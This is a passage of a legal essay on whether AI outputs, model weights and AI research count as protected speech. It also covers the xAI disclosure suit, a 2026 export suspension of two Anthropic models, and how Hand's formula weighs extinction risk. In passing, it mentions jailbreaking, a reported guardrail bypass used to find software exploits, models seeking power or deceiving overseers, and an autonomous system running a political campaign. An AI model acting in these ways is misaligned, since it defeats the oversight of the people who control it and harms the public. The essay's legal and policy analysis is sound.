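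Volokh's own version would be harder to apply to the Communist leaders convicted in *Dennis*, because it covers only speech that helps somebody carry out an attack. None of the books they taught from explains how to make a weapon that could kill a city's population. Under his exception, a judge could not justify convicting them merely by describing how terrible a revolution would be.

The harder case for Volokh is *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Any judge could have seen that an article about a nuclear weapon fell within the category his exception covers. It was difficult to tell whether the article would help anyone build a bomb, given what was already in public libraries. Judge Warren relied on the government's sworn statements and got that question largely wrong, and a judge applying Volokh's exception would have had to rely on the same statements.

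## 2023 to 2026: Whether AI models and their outputs are protected speech

Nobody doubted in 1979 that *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb was speech. Howard Morland had written it, the magazine wanted to print it, and readers could have understood it. If an AI model produces a similar article when someone asks how a hydrogen bomb works, it is much less clear that anyone has spoken.

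This matters because judges turn to Hand's formula, or to *Brandenburg*, only when the government restricts speech. When Congress regulates nuclear reactors or aircraft, it usually needs only a reasonable basis for its rules. It can make a power company guard against a one-in-a-million accident without showing that one is likely or imminent. If the law treats AI models like reactors, lawmakers can already restrict them based on expected harm alone, and the argument over Hand's formula has little to do with AI.

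An AI law could restrict a model's outputs, meaning the text, images or computer code it produces, or restrict who may have its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It could also require a licence to train or release a model, or make developers disclose facts about their models. One law may do several of these things, and the case for treating what it regulates as speech is different for each.

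### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

In March 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes wrote that "[w]e have created the first machines with First Amendment rights," though he asked readers not to take this literally. Several scholars agreed that the First Amendment probably protects what such systems produce, but disagreed about whose speech it is. Some attributed it to the programmers and Cass Sunstein attributed it to the users, while others thought a sufficiently complex AI might one day have rights of its own.

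Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, rejected all of these answers in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He ruled out first the developer and then the user as the speaker. A video game designer can build a personal story into a game, he argued, but a developer trains a language model to be able to say almost anything, including things the developer knows nothing about or would reject. The developer also can't choose the answers in advance, because the model's rules come out of training and are too complex for anyone to read. In his view, users don't speak through the model either. They ask it questions because they want something they had not thought of, and the answer is no more theirs than a human's reply would be.

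That leaves the model and the company that owns it. Salib argues that the Constitution currently protects only the speech of humans within American jurisdiction, which excludes models as well as most of the world's people. Companies do have speech rights, but only because they consist of people who have them, so a company has no speech right in words that no person spoke.

Salib still thinks the First Amendment limits how the government may regulate outputs. People have an interest in receiving them, just as Americans have an interest in hearing a foreigner abroad who has no First Amendment rights himself. People also use AI models as tools for their own speech, much as they use loudspeakers. Laws that burden listening or tools usually face intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. Salib thinks effective safety rules must block dangerous outputs well before they would cause a catastrophe,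 and he fears that strict scrutiny or *Brandenburg* would defeat many such rules.

His argument is strongest when a user asks a model a question and gets an answer. It is weaker when someone tells a model what to say in a letter to her senator, corrects the draft and sends it. She has adopted the words, so a law against sending the letter would restrict her own speech, even though a model drafted it.

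Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect judges to take the user's side more often. Both work for groups that worry about dangerous AI and want governments to be able to restrict it, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the protection. They compare a model to a paintbrush and concede that a painter controls the brush far more closely, but they doubt a court would accept that somebody who typed a prompt produced the text unintentionally. They agree with Salib that the model itself is not a speaker with rights, and argue that the crash of a falling tree doesn't become speech because somebody hears it.

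### Readers and editors

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that the search for a speaker is a mistake. He starts from the reader's right to receive information. The federal law at issue in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) let the post office hold back a Chinese communist magazine unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it burdened the addressee's own rights. Barthold concludes that the origin of a text doesn't matter.

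Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the possible objection that readers are entitled only to whatever information remains after the government has regulated its source. In *Smith*, a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller responsible for the content of every book in his shop would stock fewer of them, so the public would lose lawful books too. An AI company liable for every output would presumably make its models refuse many harmless requests.

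He also argues that developers are editors because they select the training data, decide what the model should aim for and build guardrails to block certain outputs. He considers these choices as expressive as a newspaper editor's, and says the Supreme Court recently confirmed the right to editorial choice in *Moody v. NetChoice*. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Justice Amy Coney Barrett, that protection depends on some human expressive choice about the output itself.

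*Lamont* is a difficulty for Salib's argument because the Court strongly protected American readers even though the publisher was foreign. But the law in *Lamont* singled out political propaganda. A rule that stops a model from explaining how to make a virus more deadly has a different purpose, and it raises the same unsettled question as crime-facilitating speech by a human author. Even if a court accepted all of Barthold's argument, that would not show that people have a right to receive the instructions.

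Users sometimes get dangerous outputs by "jailbreaking" a model, which means tricking it into producing something its developer trained it to refuse. If guardrails are editorial choices, as the comparison with editors suggests, the developer had already chosen to leave that material out. A law requiring developers to block it would override their choice of how much effort to put into blocking, but hardly their choice of what to say.

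Some outputs have no reader. Mark and Scher note that software converts some of a model's text into actions, such as a web search. If a model writes commands that break into a hospital's computers and another program runs them, the commands inform nobody, and it is hard to see why the First Amendment should protect them. Such outputs probably become more common as people let models act on their own.

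### The *Garcia* ruling

One of the first judges to face the question did so in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager had taken his own life after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused, in a ruling that Barthold attacks for the line "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI system behind most chatbots.)

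A judge considers a motion to dismiss before hearing the evidence, so the ruling let the lawsuit continue, and the company could still have won. The sentence Barthold quotes criticises the company's argument without ruling out that another could succeed. Even he says only that the judge concluded outputs *might* not be protected. The parties later settled, so *Garcia* remains one trial judge's early view.

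The case also matters for private lawsuits. If a chatbot's words are not speech, an injured person can sue its maker under ordinary tort law, where courts can apply Hand's negligence formula. A developer could then owe damages for failing to take a cheap precaution against an unlikely harm, without a finding that the harm was imminent.

### Model weights

Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models running on their own servers. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run these "open-weight" models. A developer can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. A government worried about catastrophe therefore has a particular reason to control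 the weights.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and teach Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but federal rules treated such software as a munition and required a licence. A federal court in California ruled that the licensing scheme restricted his speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court reasoned that object code, the version of a program meant for a machine, does not count as expression in the same way, because it instructs a computer rather than conveying ideas to people. They add that the case does not bind other courts, and that Snuffle was protected because Bernstein used it the way scholars use speech.

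Weights look more like object code than like Snuffle's source code. Nobody writes them, and engineers do not discuss the billions or trillions of individual numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise distinguishes source code, which people use to exchange ideas, from weights, which mainly instruct machines.

An article on the legal website Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", so laws restricting them should face strict scrutiny. The article concedes that this is contestable. Its argument relies on how developers make the models and what they make them from, but something made from speech is not necessarily speech. For example, a machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses also owes its abilities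 to human writing, but the machine is not speech.

A better argument for some protection is that researchers study weights to learn how models work, so publishing weights gives other people information, as publishing a large table of measurements would. Even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which denies that a chatbot's opinions are communications from one human to another, doesn't claim that the First Amendment has no bearing on weights.

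But a government that restricts weights because of what a model can do is not objecting to the information in them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which Mark and Scher quote, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when assessing the government's interest. Other courts have let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, and upheld restrictions on files for making untraceable "ghost guns". Some of these judges considered the software speech and others did not, but the government won either way. If a court treated weights similarly, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny even if it agreed that they were speech.

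### Training, research and release

Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train and run a model have a stronger claim to protection than the weights. People write these algorithms, usually in Python, and students learn many of them in graduate courses. A law that stopped engineers from sharing a training method would look much like a law against sharing Snuffle. But Mark and Scher note that a company's private code might get less protection than a professor's.

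Even if the algorithm is protected, the government might still be able to control its use. Instructions for building a reactor may be speech, but building one is not. Mark and Scher similarly distinguish a skyscraper's plans, which communicate ideas between architects and engineers, from its lift shafts and fire exits, which are functional. They admit that expression and function are harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce expression. The two are easier to separate during training, before the model has generated any output for users.

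Research papers are the clearest case, since the First Amendment plainly protects academic writing. Some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher warn that using such a scheme to block publication would be a classic prior restraint. The government would need to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and they find no clear precedent for meeting that standard with a speculative risk, even one to human survival. The closest precedent is the case against *The Progressive*, but only one trial judge ruled on it, and the government could at least point to nuclear bombs that had already exploded.

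They are more hopeful about requiring a licence to release a model. An AI developer could have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, much as aircraft makers must get approval for a new design and drug companies must test a new medicine before selling it. If models or their outputs are speech, this requirement would still be a prior restraint, but of a kind that courts accept when the procedure is fair. The rules must state clearly what the government will approve and refuse, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Not all of these safeguards would be needed if licensing decisions did not depend on content.

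A court could decide that parts of the scheme regulate content and apply strict scrutiny to them. The paper proposes tests that target dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its overseers, and contrasts this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But most tests consist of reading what a model writes, and a test for bioweapon instructions has to look at the subject matter. Training a model to pass the tests may also unintentionally change its other answers, including their political slant.

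Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive even that. They rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which Chief Justice Roberts upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They argue that an open model that could help terrorists would likewise free them from limits on their resources. But they overlook that Roberts's ruling did not extend to independent speech. A developer that has no connection to any terrorist group and publishes weights for everyone is closer to an independent speaker than to someone who teaches such a group directly.

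Vagle considers it unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme for them include First Amendment protections regardless. Clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal would place little burden on the government. The burden would be greater if a court also demanded evidence that a particular disaster was likely.

### What developers must disclose

Disclosure laws require companies to make statements about their own products. Such statements are certainly speech by someone with First Amendment rights, but a court may give them less protection than a chatbot's answer would get under Barthold's theory.

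California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of the data they trained it on. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state and asked for an order blocking the law while the case continued.

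On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. He thought xAI was unlikely to win its First Amendment claim, according to the extracts in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He said the law probably compels only commercial speech, because the summaries help people decide which model to use or rely on. xAI had also argued that California wanted to influence its models' views by exposing data with hidden biases. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself suggested that aim.

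xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, a phrase Weld (2026) quotes in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* and one that belongs to intermediate scrutiny. At the hearing on 18 November the judges of the Ninth Circuit seemed sceptical of xAI. They mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

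Bernal, unlike the judge in *Garcia*, assessed the strength of a First Amendment claim, but only to predict who would probably win. The ruling doesn't address whether the outputs of Grok, xAI's chatbot, are speech, because AB 2013 doesn't restrict them. Its reasoning may not extend to every safety disclosure. A list of data sources is factual, but a developer might object that having to estimate the chance of catastrophe would force it to endorse a contested opinion.

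### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a federal directive issued under export law led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to disable two AI models for 18 days. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, a version with fewer guardrails, to selected companies. On 12 June the government directed it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the directive covered its own foreign employees and that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

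The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the model's guardrails and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) names that company as Amazon, citing CNN. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It adds that Anthropic denied the government had ever raised this.

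The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had often used such private letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Hoefer asks whether the "export" is the weights, the computation or the capability when a customer abroad sends a question to a model in the United States. The weights stayed in the United States and the customer received only outputs, so the order is closer to a restriction on information than a ban on shipping the model would be.

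Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access began to return the next day. Anthropic's reported objections were practical. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes its argument that the bypass was narrow, that other models could find the same "relatively simple" flaws, and that applying such a standard across the industry would halt new releases. If other models could find the same flaws, suspending these two prevented little harm.

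Commentators did raise the First Amendment. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) called the order an "unambiguous violation", reasoning that AI models are speech because they are code and *Bernstein* made code speech. The argument uses "code" in two senses, since Bernstein's program was text he wrote for other people to read and a model's weights are not. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, also dismissed the "code is speech" slogan, but he thought the First Amendment raised the most important legal questions in AI. He wanted lawyers to find good cases for the claim that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression, and he asked who, apart from the AI companies, would have standing (the legal right to bring such a case).

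An American customer might be able to challenge the order, because the plaintiff in *Lamont* was a reader, not the publisher. The government would reply that its order covered only foreign nationals and that Anthropic had shut out everyone else. But if a court treated access to a model as speech, the order would have been hard to defend under the licensing rules that Mark and Scher describe, because the government had published no standard for granting or refusing permission and, by Anthropic's account, had not explained what the danger was.

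## Hand's formula applied to AI catastrophe

If courts treat at least some AI outputs, weights or research as speech, a government has to justify restricting them. A small chance of human extinction is not enough under the *Brandenburg* test, because the harm is neither imminent nor likely, but it can justify almost any restriction under Hand's formula.

### Eight billion deaths, or ten thousand

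The numbers in this example are only illustrations. Imagine a law that forbids developers to publish the weights of their most capable models. Without the law, there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive. The law cuts that chance by one hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%. The expected number of deaths falls by

(0.001 − 0.00099) × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000.

Under the formula, the law averts 80,000 expected deaths, even though there is only a one in 100,000 chance that it makes any difference to whether humanity survives. If the initial chance of extinction were one in a million, the same law would avert 80 expected deaths.

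To compare these figures with the burden on speech, a judge has to put both in the same units. If the judge considers the damage to free speech as bad as 1,000 deaths, the law passes easily at a 0.1% chance of extinction and fails at one in a million. The result changes at one in 80,000, and nobody can tell whether the chance of extinction from AI is above or below that, because humanity has never gone extinct and there is no record to estimate a rate from.

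The results are very different for an attack that kills 10,000 people. The table shows the expected number of deaths a law prevents if it cuts the chance of each disaster by one hundredth.

| Chance without the law | Disaster kills eight billion | Disaster kills 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 80 | 0.0001 |

Even if the smaller attack were certain without the law, the law would avert only 100 expected deaths, too few to justify a burden as bad as 1,000 deaths. A law that halved the chance of the attack would pass only if the chance without it was above 20%. For a disaster of this size, the formula has roughly the same effect as a probability floor, and a judge who used it would rarely silence anyone over a remote danger.

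The formula loses that restraint as the harm grows, because a large enough harm outweighs free speech however highly a judge values it. A judge might try to restore the restraint by valuing free speech at a million deaths instead of 1,000. The extinction law would then fail at a 0.1% chance of extinction, but it would pass at any chance above 1.25%. The harm can also grow, because extinction would prevent every later generation. If the judge counts eight trillion future people, a chance of one in a million is again enough for the law to avert 80,000 expected deaths.

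Hand thought it irrational to disregard a harm because it would come later, unless one cares nothing for future people. But he was writing about people who would be alive to suffer a revolution. Whether people are harmed by never being born is a separate question, and the answer could change the formula's result a thousandfold.

### What the published estimates measure

Most published estimates are far above one in a million, but they differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The Harvard audience, which had chosen to attend an event on the subject,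 gave a median of about 50% beforehand. If the law again cuts the chance by one hundredth of its value, it averts four million expected deaths on the researchers' median and 40 million on the audience's.

Asking more respondents does not necessarily produce better evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The paper cautions that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

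None of these figures comes from a method tested against past extinctions, but they show that many people who know the technology well consider the danger more than negligible. If 5% is roughly right, the government doesn't need an argument about tiny probabilities, because a one-in-twenty chance of losing everyone would be an extraordinary risk. It would still not count as likely under *Brandenburg*.

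A judge would also be wrong to multiply 5% by eight billion deaths, because that pairs the probability of any catastrophe with the gravity of the worst one, as Vinson did in *Dennis*. The researchers were asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, and people could survive disempowerment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and that could also mean something short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees.

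*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a probability of extinction means little without its time span and assumptions. For example, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A judge can't average these figures, because each is the probability of a different event.

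Applying the formula also requires an estimate of how much a particular restriction would reduce the danger, which is harder to find than an estimate of the danger itself. The closest available is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions in place, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks. But the experts considered many precautions together, so we cannot tell from their answers what a limit on publishing model weights would achieve by itself. The definition of catastrophe also includes purely financial disasters, so a judge could not treat every catastrophic outcome as a million deaths.

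### When a tiny probability decides everything

Many people think something has gone wrong when a one-in-a-million danger settles an argument. Philosophers call one version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. The passer-by is almost sure the stranger is lying. But however small a chance the passer-by gives the story, the stranger can name a number of lives so large that the expected number saved seems to justify handing over the wallet. Anyone who always acts on such calculations will be easy to exploit, and will neglect ordinary, well-understood problems for stories that are almost certainly false.

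A restriction on speech can also have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Researchers outside the AI companies study published weights to learn how models work and where they fail. A ban on publishing weights would prevent some of that research, including, perhaps, a discovery that would have made a dangerous model safe. In the first example, the law lowered the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If the loss of safety research raised it by 0.002 points, the law would add 80,000 expected deaths overall. Nobody can measure either number, so a judge applying the formula could uphold the law or strike it down depending on which risk came to mind.

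The restriction also has more ordinary drawbacks, which matter most when the probability of disaster is low. Salib wants strong safety rules for AI but also thinks it has immense potential, and cites an antibiotic that scientists discovered with its help. In the one-in-a-million case, the law averts 80 expected deaths, so it would do more harm than good if it delayed a single medical discovery that would have saved 100 people.

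People also withhold more speech than a law requires. MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites the Supreme Court's warning, in the libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan*, that fear of ruinous damages "dampens the vigor and limits the variety of public debate". If the government banned the publication of dangerous AI research, a careful laboratory might keep quiet about a flaw in its model that it could lawfully describe, and other laboratories would be slower to fix the same flaw. This loss belongs in C, the burden of the restriction, but part of it is also an increase in the danger the law is meant to reduce.

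The main reply to the tiny-probability objection is that ignoring a small chance is also a choice. A judge who strikes down the law in the first example because the danger is too remote still accepts 80,000 more expected deaths, if the 0.1% estimate is right and the law has no harmful side effects. Governments also act on small probabilities elsewhere. They require nuclear reactors to withstand accidents that will almost certainly never happen, and few people object to this as a case of Pascal's mugging.

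But engineers can test a valve, count how often it fails and work out how several failures would combine, so a one-in-a-million estimate for a reactor can rest on a great deal of evidence. The only evidence for the stranger's story is his word. The objection is therefore much weaker against a small probability derived from tests and a plausible account of how the disaster would happen than against one picked because it sounded modest. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI fall between the two, because researchers can describe how it might happen and test some of the steps but have to guess at the others.

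### Kogan's argument that the risk is too speculative

In May 2023, hundreds of public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, Ilan Kogan (2025) argues that American regulators can do little about this risk. He writes that the outputs of sophisticated AI systems are protected speech in many important cases, and that these systems are unlikely to be risky enough to override that protection. He considers this a good result because the First Amendment helps the country benefit from new technology by blocking unnecessary regulation of speculative risks.

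Kogan's conclusion fits current law on criminal advocacy, and *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) likewise argues that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the gravity of its harms. But Kogan's conclusion depends on the disputed premise that the outputs are speech, and on what "speculative" means. If it means improbable, most of the estimates above, though uncertain, contradict it. If it means unproven, Kogan has a stronger argument, because the government normally has to justify restricting speech, and a survey of opinions is weak evidence for a prediction about an unprecedented event.

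People have learned more about AI since Kogan published in March 2025. The expert study of late 2025 estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within about five years for most of the listed risks. In June 2026 the federal government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that in October OpenAI announced further progress in mathematics and released a collection of manuscripts. These developments make it harder to dismiss large harms from AI as science fiction. But they are better evidence of what the systems can do than of how likely they are to end humanity, so Kogan's doubts about extinction have held up better than similar doubts about a major cyberattack would have.

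### Whether there is time for an answer or an arrest

Even a well-supported estimate of a distant danger would not meet *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement. Defenders of that requirement argue that counterspeech, police work or listeners' second thoughts can prevent a distant harm, that distant events are hard to predict, and that officials are biased. They have in mind a person who urges others to break the law. An AI model might write text that persuades people to do harm, or supply information that helps them build a weapon. It might also pursue a goal through a series of steps that no person directs.

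Counterspeech is still a good remedy for persuasive text that everyone can see. If a model writes a thousand posts calling for an attack on a power station, opponents can answer them, and can use AI to do it. Counterspeech works less well in private conversation, because a chatbot can adapt its arguments to one user for weeks without anyone else reading them. Al-Timimi also spoke in private, at a house where he had the phones turned off, but he could address only the people in the room. One model can hold a separate private conversation with each of a million users.

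Counterspeech works by replacing false beliefs with true ones, so it can make things worse when the truth would help someone build a weapon. Mark and Scher describe how physicists in the United States, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, voluntarily withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished report indicated that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American report would have corrected their error, which was protecting people.

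The graphite case supports secrecy better than the case of *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, because outsiders soon pieced together the bomb's secret from public sources. But the graphite case doesn't show that the government needed to restrict speech, because the scientists chose to keep quiet. They were also a small group who feared the same enemy. AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries and might find it harder to agree to keep quiet.

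If an AI system acts by itself, there may be no listener to argue with. A command that shuts down a hospital's computers takes effect even if someone has argued against it. A person can order the system to stop, but that is control rather than argument, and it works only if the system obeys.

Police intervention works better against the first two kinds of danger. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to commit a crime must still buy equipment, travel or recruit helpers, and the police can watch for this. Someone with instructions for a weapon usually needs materials as well. Even Warren, who banned the hydrogen bomb article, thought that building the bomb would take a large industrial base. Police work is less reliable where a few people could make a weapon with ordinary equipment. Salib wrote in 2024 that advanced AI systems could already help non-experts synthesise dangerous chemicals. If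 millions of people can get such help, the police do not know whom to watch and would do better to monitor purchases of the materials.

If an AI system acts by itself, the police might arrest the person who started it, and a company can disable a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Neither step helps much if the weights are already on thousands of private computers. Mark and Scher observe that governments tend to regulate after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster before regulating AI may be too late, because people might never recover from a catastrophe caused by a system more intelligent than themselves.

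The argument for acting before any danger is imminent is strongest for a disaster that would leave nobody able to correct it. After an AI system has stolen money or shut down a hospital, engineers and lawmakers can still learn from the failure and prevent the next one. However, the probability of a disaster that nobody could correct is also the hardest to estimate.

### Second thoughts and predictions

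Someone who leaves an angry meeting or reads a violent essay by an AI model may feel differently the next morning. But a chatbot that the user returns to every day can renew its arguments each time, so delay may strengthen their effect. In a talk reported in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), Inyoung Cheong expressed concern about AI content that interferes with its recipients' free will. She doubts that lawsuits over defective products will protect them enough, because the injured person would have to prove that the company foresaw the risk and that the output directly caused the harm. If she is right that some outputs bypass a person's judgment, time for reflection is a poor safeguard against them. Yet people have often said the same of pamphlets and speeches whose arguments they feared, so a court would need evidence that the output did more than persuade.

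Reflection protects the public much less against information about weapons, because it has to dissuade everyone who wants to use that information. If a million people read a set of instructions and one in 100,000 has a settled intention to use them, ten will still be dangerous after everyone else has reconsidered. An AI system that acts by itself has no anger that could cool with time, but its makers can build in a pause in which a person must approve the next step.

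A judge can estimate what an angry crowd will do in the next ten minutes, but not what it will do next year, and the same is true of a crowd that has read something an AI wrote. Timing matters less when predicting harm from information. Schauer, in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, asks whether publishing bomb-making instructions causes bombings in the sense of making them more probable. He separates the effects of a single act of speech from the effects of a whole class. It may be possible to learn whether attacks become more common where recipes are easy to find, even if it is impossible to say whether a particular reader will ever build a bomb. Accurate instructions will also still work in ten years, so predicting whether they will work does not get harder with time.

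This helps only where there have been enough attacks to count. No such record exists for a weapon that could kill most of humanity, and a prediction about next week is almost as hard as one about next year. The same is true of a system that acts by itself. Engineers can test it many times before release, which nobody could do with the Communist Party, but the tests may not include the situation in which it fails. Nobody can read a model's learned rules well enough to foresee its response to every new request. Requiring the harm to be imminent therefore would not make a judge's prediction much more accurate, but it would delay any restriction until very little time was left.

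### Whether officials can be trusted with the power

An imminence requirement protects against biased officials, and the case for that protection is at least as strong for persuasive AI text as it was for the Communists' pamphlets. If a government can decide which arguments are too persuasive for a chatbot to make, it can influence what millions of people read through a single rule. Barthold calls the alarm over AI the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies. Those earlier panics are a reason to distrust an official who wants to suppress an argument because of what might happen years later, though they do not prove that the current alarm is mistaken.

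The danger of bias is smaller when the government suppresses technical instructions, since a recipe for a virus does not favour a party or an opinion. Officials can still misuse secrecy to hide their own mistakes, or exaggerate what a document reveals. Masur bases his defence of a probability floor on the government's better information and on people's tendency to overestimate vivid, unlikely dangers. The government's advantage is less clear with AI, because the companies that build the models often know more about them than it does. A judge may therefore hear an uninformed official on one side and a company with a financial interest on the other. The tendency to overestimate vivid dangers applies fully to AI, because few dangers, if any, are more vivid than the end of humanity.

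A rule that stops AI systems from breaking into computers gives officials little chance to favour one opinion over another. But autonomous systems can also take part in politics. The Knight Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, write the messages, make the videos and decide where to publish them. An alarmed state legislature responds by banning autonomous electioneering by AI. The legislators might be right that such a campaign would damage elections, but they would be deciding for themselves how dangerous it was, and some of them would be its targets.

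## Legal routes by which an unlikely AI catastrophe could justify restricting speech

No brief, ruling or article from 2025 or 2026 seems to invoke *Dennis* or Hand's formula as a reason to restrict AI, although a web search would miss many court filings. Kogan comes closest, weighing extinction against free speech, but sides with free speech. Government lawyers would gain little by citing *Dennis*, which Healy calls abandoned doctrine. But judges could give weight to a grave but unlikely harm under at least five other legal theories, without naming the formula.

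The available legal theories depend on the law, so this section uses three hypothetical laws as examples. A weights ban would forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that scores above a danger threshold in government tests. A blocking duty would require companies to stop their chatbots from giving answers that help someone make a biological weapon. A planning duty would require the largest developers to publish a safety plan describing how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find one.

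### Holding that *Brandenburg* does not apply

*Brandenburg* applies to advocacy of crime. But a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus does not urge anyone to do anything, and no court has found that a model can intend a crime. The Knight Institute points out that the landmark free speech cases, including *Brandenburg*, were about "human choices to say specific things". If the *Brandenburg* test does not apply, the government does not have to prove that the harm is imminent or likely.

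This argument is probably correct for technical answers, since most lower courts already decline to apply *Brandenburg* to instructions for crimes. But it helps the government less than it seems to. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia listed incitement with obscenity and fighting words among the few kinds of speech that the government may punish for their content. Speech outside those exceptions normally keeps its full protection. A developer could therefore use the same argument against the government, saying that a model intends nothing, so its answers can't be incitement and a law against them must pass strict scrutiny.

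The government avoids strict scrutiny only if it can also show that an AI's answers are nobody's protected speech, which is what Salib argues. He thinks lawmakers would then have "significant, but not limitless" freedom to write safety rules.

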